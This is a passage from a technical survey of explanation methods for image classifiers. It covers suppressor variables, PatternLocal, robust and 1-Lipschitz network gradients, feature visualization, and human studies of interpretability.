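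log Σ exp(xⱼ/v) − log Σ exp(−xⱼ/v).

At (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) with v = 0.1, the gradient is about (10, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5). The four empty positions are distractors in this image, but raising the value at any of them makes it less likely that a label of −1 is hidden there. So even the best possible classifier leaks here, though less than the plain sum, which weights all five positions equally.

The theorem holds if the distractor stays in the same place and is unrelated to the signal within each class. Photographs may often violate these conditions. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses the background to judge the lighting and so detects objects better. Such a background would be a suppressor, and a good classifier would have a nonzero gradient there.

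The same paper tests whether *whitening*, which transforms the inputs so that they are uncorrelated, reduces the effect of suppressors. In the s and d example, the whitening that changes the inputs least gives weights in the ratio 2 to −1. The second input still has a nonzero weight, but it is now a mixture of x₁ and x₂ that is correlated with s.

### PatternLocal

An older method for linear models, called *Pattern*, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. The output x₁ − x₂ equals s, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and the suppressor x₂ gets 0. For the ridge model with λ = 1, the scores are 0.6 and 0.2. By this measure, the penalty has made x₂ more important, because the output now contains some of d.

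Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea to nonlinear models with a method called *PatternLocal*. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs around the input of interest, for example with LIME.
2. Apply this linear model to the training data, giving more weight to examples close to that input.
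3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with the linear model's output, divided by the variance of that output plus a small constant for stability.

In one example, the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁·s₂. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁·s₂, and its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor x₃ has the largest derivative. PatternLocal gave x₃ a score close to zero in a simulation with 2,500 examples.

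Gjølbye and colleagues also derive a score of exactly zero for any weighting that depends only on distance. But their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and giving nearby examples more weight changes these. In the s and d example with bell-curve data, a Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 1 gives scores in the ratio 2 to −1, the same as the ridge weights at λ = 1. A much wider weighting removes the suppressor, and narrower weightings remove less of it, until a very narrow one gives (1, −1) again.

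PatternLocal was tested on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 artificial 64-by-64-pixel images. Each image contains one or two shapes made of four squares on a noisy background, and the correct attribution map consists of the shapes' pixels. In some versions the noise is smooth, so background pixels near a shape share its noise and can act as suppressors. The measures of error included the share of the attribution outside the shapes and how far the attribution would have to move to match them.

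PatternLocal did significantly better than all the other methods when the label depended on the combination of two shapes. It also did so when a single shape could move and rotate, provided the noise was not smooth. With smooth noise and a moving shape, PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, but was no better than two edge detectors and sometimes worse.

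An edge detector doesn't use the network, so it can't explain what the network does. Its success shows that methods can score well on the benchmark partly by finding sharp shapes. The edge detectors failed on example brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's did, but the comparison did not include SmoothGrad.

The researchers tuned every method's settings against the correct maps on separate images. This is fair to all the methods, but real datasets have no correct maps to tune against. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples similar to the input, and works best when the same pixel means roughly the same thing in every image. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this realistic for standardised medical scans but doubtful for ordinary photographs.

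### True to the model or true to the data

The BlockMNIST and suppressor tests compare an attribution map with the relation between inputs and labels. The main objection is that an attribution may be meant to describe the model instead. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between describing the model and describing the data depends on the application, using credit risk and biological discovery as examples.

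Suppose x₁ − x₂ is a lender's credit score. An applicant who wants to raise the score needs to know about x₂, because lowering it by 1 raises the score by 1. A biologist who uses the same formula to look for causes of a disease would be misled by x₂, because changing the disturbance wouldn't change s.

Scores based on covariance can also be high for a measurement the model ignores. If we add a third measurement, x₃ = s, to the example and leave the model as x₁ − x₂, the model ignores x₃. But x₃ has a covariance of 1 with the output, so Pattern scores it as highly as x₁. PatternLocal uses the model's approximate output instead of the true label. Gjølbye and colleagues say this keeps it faithful to the model, but it doesn't prevent this problem.

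Testing faithfulness to the model requires knowing what the model does as well as how the data were generated. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even a model with 100% accuracy may not have learned the true rule, so it designs both the data and the network by hand. However, a handmade network may not be typical of trained ones. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines importance through interventions on the model's input. Under that kind of definition, x₂ is important, and the gradient (1, −1) correctly includes it.

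The difference matters to a developer whose saliency map highlights a watermark. The network might be using the watermark as a shortcut to the label, and would fail on images without it. But *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a watermark unrelated to the label can also be highlighted, because the network uses it to cancel unwanted variation. That network may do just as well without the watermark, just as x₁ − x₂ still equals s when d is zero. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the map alone, and also has to check whether watermarks and labels are correlated in the training data.

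## What people can read in regularized gradients and synthesised images

If a network responds to the strokes that people use to read a digit, changing its prediction from 3 to 8 should require making the image look more like an 8. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested this on handwritten digits and house numbers. They altered images by following a network's gradient until the network predicted a chosen wrong digit, then asked people what they saw.

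Eleven people each judged 30 altered images, one for every combination of ten original digits and three networks. One network was trained normally, one with a gradient penalty, and one with *distillation*, a defence in which a network learns from the softened probabilities of an earlier one. Without knowing the original digit, participants entered the two most plausible labels or marked the image as unrecognisable. The table shows how often they put the network's wrong answer first, and how often its mistake counted as reasonable, meaning that they listed the wrong answer first or second or marked the image as unrecognisable.

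| Images and measure | Ordinary | Distilled | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: wrong answer first | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Handwritten digits: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| House numbers: wrong answer first | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| House numbers: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

The penalised network did best in every row, but this was a pilot study. The 330 judgements were spread over six combinations of network and dataset, so each percentage is based on about 55. The differences in reasonable mistakes between the ordinary and the penalised network had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The definition of "reasonable" is also generous, since an attack that ruins the picture counts in the network's favour. And a network that resists small changes probably needs larger ones before its prediction changes, which would make the original digit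 harder to see regardless of what the network responds to.

The participants judged altered images, not gradient maps. Ross and Doshi-Velez also thought the penalised networks' gradients looked smoother and made more sense, but they made no quantitative claim about this. They preferred the penalty to SmoothGrad because attackers use the raw gradient, so a smoothed map may hide a network's sensitivity to the background, while the penalty reduces that sensitivity.

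### Images made with robust classifiers

The same effect appears in larger photographs. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) used one adversarially trained classifier to generate and edit images by following the gradient of a class score, and the results resembled the chosen class. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) found the same for a classifier that averages its predictions over noisy copies of the input, but not for an ordinary one. The changes to a 224 by 224 photograph were large, covering the same distance as changing every pixel value by a tenth of its range. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used such gradients to steer a diffusion model towards a class.

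A recognisable lion in a synthesised image shows that the network's lion category overlaps with ours, but the network may still separate lions from golden retrievers at a different boundary. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four strong adversarially trained ImageNet networks and searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two of the networks confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then each chose between the two classes for 168 of the 1,008 images.

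People largely agreed with each other. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four networks' answers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make two networks disagree. The networks' average had to be 50%, because the two networks gave opposite answers for each image and exactly one of them matched each participant. But the similar scores do show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. A network that drew its boundaries where people do would have scored far above 50%, and its rivals would have scored below 50%.

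Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, which is well above chance but substantially below the 81.3% agreement between participants. Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier study on small images in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Robust training seems to bring a network's categories closer to ours, though they still differ.

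### The gradient of a 1-Lipschitz network

Some networks have a strict limit on their gradient built in. The score f of a *1-Lipschitz* network can't change by more than the distance that the input moves: |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, studied such networks for two classes, labelled 1 and −1, where the sign of f gives the prediction. Training minimises

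(average of f over class −1) − (average of f over class 1) + λ × average of max(0, m − y·f(x)).

The first two terms push the average scores of the classes apart, and the last penalises any example whose score isn't at least m on the correct side. Because f can't be steep, minimising this loss is equivalent to an *optimal transport* problem, which pairs the examples of one class with those of the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. (The last term also affects how much weight each example gets in the pairing.)

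Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient of the best possible f at an example x points along the line between x and its partner z. The scores of the two partners differ by exactly ‖x − z‖, the most that the limit allows, so the score must change at the maximum rate along the entire line. This is possible only if the gradient has length 1 and points along the line. If the two classes are separated by a gap and m is small enough, the point x − f(x)∇f(x) lies on the decision boundary, and no boundary point is closer to x.

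For example, let one class lie on the line x₁ = 2 and the other on x₁ = −2, with f = x₁. At (2, 5), the gradient is (1, 0) and the score is 2. Moving 2 units against the gradient reaches the boundary at (0, 5), and moving 4 units reaches the point's partner in the other class, (−2, 5). Along this path, the exact derivative also gives the response to large changes, so an attribution that describes one also describes the other.

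The theorem describes the ideal solution, which a trained network only approximates. Partners are also close in pixel values, but that doesn't make them meaningful counterparts. Serrurier and colleagues found that following the gradient changed digits and faces in understandable ways, but the changes were less clear on ImageNet, possibly because it has 1,000 classes.

The gradient maps were compared with ClickMe, a collection of maps of the regions that people consider important in ImageNet photographs. The alignment score is the rank correlation between a network's map and the human map, divided by the typical agreement between people. The 1-Lipschitz networks had higher alignment scores than over 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to match the human maps. The 1-Lipschitz networks reached 67% accuracy, or 70% with twice as many parameters, compared with 75% for an ordinary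 network of the same design.

The maps also did better in tests that didn't involve people. On ImageNet, the correlation between the importance of pixels and the effect of removing them was 0.240, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary network. The maps were still far from stable under small input changes. Their instability was 0.60, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary network, on a scale where 0 means the ranking is unchanged and 1 means it is unrelated to the original.

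Serrurier and colleagues conclude that these networks don't need SmoothGrad because their plain and smoothed maps are nearly the same. The evidence is good for small images. On Fashion-MNIST, the distance between the two maps was about a tenth of the distance for an ordinary network, but on ImageNet it was only 14% smaller. The ImageNet maps can't be interchangeable, since SmoothGrad scored 0.001 on the removal test and the plain gradient scored 0.240. Part of this difference may arise because the plain maps used absolute values, while the formula given for SmoothGrad keeps the signs.

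High alignment means the gradient is large where people see important features. It doesn't establish that the network uses those regions as people do, and a map that outlined the main object in every picture would probably also score well. Serrurier and colleagues suggest that their networks rely less on spurious correlations. Testing this would require images in which those correlations no longer hold.

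### Ratings and predictions

Designers of explanations can use ratings of clarity or trust to learn which displays people find readable or convincing. But these ratings can't establish whether people have understood the network. The 65 graduate students, for example, placed more trust in less accurate networks.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured confidence and understanding separately. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six vision transformers. For each feature, they showed people a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it is active. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In another, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 participants.

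Features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, got the highest average confidence, 3.68. They also got the lowest clicking score, 71 on a scale where 50 is chance, while a network of the same size trained with labels scored 86. Features active in small regions were easier to understand. Across the six networks, the ClickMe score, which measures the overlap between the regions a network uses and the regions people attend to, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the clicking score. Six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the weak correlation is a reason not to treat the ClickMe score as a measure of understanding.

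Prediction tasks need a proper baseline. In a common version, people see the images that activate a feature most and those that activate it least, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could rule out the image that resembled the least activating examples. In an earlier study, people had scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. Those scores are 23 points above the baseline for the ResNet-50 and more than 26 above it for the transformer, which reverses their order.

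### Building an image that excites a unit

*Feature visualization* uses the input gradient to build a new image. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activation of a chosen unit, which can be a neuron, a group of neurons or a class logit. This is an inverse problem because the network computes an activation from an image, while the user wants to find an image that produces a high activation. A great many images do, and an unconstrained search usually ends in one that looks like static.

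Suppose a unit computes x₁ + 3x₂, where x₂ is zero in every real image. We synthesise the image that maximizes this output minus a penalty of ½(x₁² + kx₂²), which keeps the image from growing without limit. With k = 1 the result is (1, 3), which consists mostly of a pattern that never occurs in the data. With k = 100 it is (1, 0.03), which looks realistic. But a unit that computes x₁ alone gives (1, 0), which is nearly the same image. The stronger penalty therefore makes it hard to distinguish a unit that is highly sensitive to x₂ from one that ignores it.

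*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) arranges the available methods on a spectrum, from searching without regularization, which produces adversarial examples, to picking real images from the dataset. Each method in between adds an assumption that doesn't come from the network.

| Method | What it does | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Neighbouring pixels are mostly alike |
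| Blurring | Blurs the image at every step | Images contain little fine detail |
| Random transformations | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image before every step | Small movements don't change what an image shows |
| Fourier parameterization | Adjusts waves instead of pixels, scaled by their usual strength in photographs | Coarse waves are stronger than fine ones |
| Learned prior | Favours images that a separate model considers realistic | Whatever that model learned from its own training images |

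Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced the total variation penalty in 2015, the same year that blurring and random shifts were introduced. Total variation and blurring suppress edges along with the noise. Random shifts are more selective. If a pattern alternates from pixel to pixel, moving it by one pixel reverses its sign, so it tends to subtract from the activation in one position what it adds in the next. The same shift leaves coarse shapes almost unchanged.

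The Fourier parameterization is harder to classify because it changes the path of the search but not its objective. In the example with k = 1, suppose each step moves x₁ by 0.1 times its derivative and x₂ by only 0.001 times its own. After 100 steps the image is about (1, 0.29), and after 10,000 it is (1, 3). Stopping early therefore works like a penalty on x₂, as in Landweber iteration. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether their version only speeds up the search or also regularizes it. They stopped after 2,560 steps, when the images still seemed to be improving.

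Learned priors give the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues point out that it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network and which from the prior. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed regularizers may introduce outside biases, and proposes a method based on a diffusion model. But a diffusion model is also an outside influence, and a much stronger one than a smoothness penalty.

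Following a robust classifier's gradient can produce recognisable images without an image prior. Training then introduces the assumption about images that a prior would otherwise supply, and the resulting picture describes the robust network, not the ordinary one. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) goes further, aiming to use the density defined by the logits to build a single model that classifies, resists attacks and generates images.

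### Fixing the magnitudes

The 2017 method works poorly on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that its images for a vision transformer contained far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). Their method, MACO, sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases. The rationale is that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO also adds random noise and crops the image at random during the search.

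This prior is weaker than an image generator, but it still determines much of what a viewer sees. Suppose an image consists of a coarse wave with magnitude 10 and a fine wave with magnitude 0.1, and a unit responds only to the fine one. MACO moves the fine wave into the best position for the unit. The coarse wave doesn't affect the unit, so it stays where it started and dominates the picture. Fel and colleagues reduce such problems with a transparency map, which averages the gradients from all the steps and fades out regions where they were small. The map can hide an irrelevant region, but it can't separate two waves in the same place.

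MACO's images scored as more natural than the 2017 method's on every measure in the paper. For images from a ResNet, another classifier recognised 90% of MACO's and 20% of the older method's. In another network, removing the transparency map, the cropping and the noise raised the class logit from 5.1 to 11.7 but made the images less natural. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation, and that showing a spurious feature may require an unnatural image.

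*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes real images that activate a unit and builds a new image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution, instead of maximising the unit's activation. It compares distributions by sorting both sets of values and matching them in order. If a channel has values (0, 0, 0, 5) at four positions in the real images and (4, 5, 6, 5) in the new image, the method lowers the 6 to 5 and pushes the other three values towards zero. This discourages the repeated patterns that are common in older visualizations. Görgün and colleagues report that people found the results easier to understand, but a user might learn as much by looking at the real images directly.

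### Synthetic images against real examples

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) made that comparison for the 2017 method in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that activate a channel of the Inception V1 network very strongly or very weakly, and chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The example images were either synthetic or real photographs.

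In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with real ones. Without any examples, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with real images and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was larger, at 72% with synthetic images and 91% with real ones. Experts did no better than lay people, and using channels selected as easy to interpret made little difference. When participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, which makes it harder to rule out answers, they scored about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a real one.

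The synthetic images were therefore informative, but less so than real photographs. The test favoured real photographs in one way. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. If a unit responds to fur and the real examples also show grass, a participant who chooses new photographs with grass will often be right without understanding the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. They also chose new photographs from the extremes of each channel's activation range, so accuracy on more typical images might be lower.

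Fel and colleagues used a task that depends more on identifying what causes a unit to activate. Their 174 participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and were asked which copy activates the unit more. MACO's images helped significantly more than the 2017 method's images, which didn't help significantly more than showing no visualization. The experiment had no condition with real example images, so whether MACO's images would help more than those is unknown.

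### How a unit treats the synthetic image

One reason for the weak results may be that networks process synthetic images differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's activations in Inception V1 for a class's visualization and for real images of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for photographs of crocodiles were about as similar to those for the crocodile visualization as to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity to the visualization rose only in the last third. They also found that 2% to 4% of the units in several ResNets were never active for any ImageNet training image. Visualizations of channels in which every unit was silent looked no different from those of active channels, so a convincing picture doesn't prove that the network uses what it shows.

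Geirhos and colleagues also prove that someone who knows exactly which images activate a unit most and least can still infer little about its activation on other images. For example, with inputs between 0 and 1, the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both peak at (1, 1) and are lowest at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical. But at (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. A reader can distinguish the units by their plain gradients, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

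This is a worst-case result, and people can do better in practice, as they did in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, with 82% accuracy. The theorem also has an exception for functions with a small, known limit on their slope. For example, if a 1-Lipschitz score ranges over 20 units, every image within a distance of 10 from the peak must score in the upper half of that range.

Units that behave more linearly may also be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues started from real images that strongly activate a unit, changed them step by step to activate it even more, and measured how much the gradient turned along the way. Units whose gradient turned less over the first two steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (correlation −0.36). Over all 512 steps, the correlation was −0.13, which could easily be due to chance.
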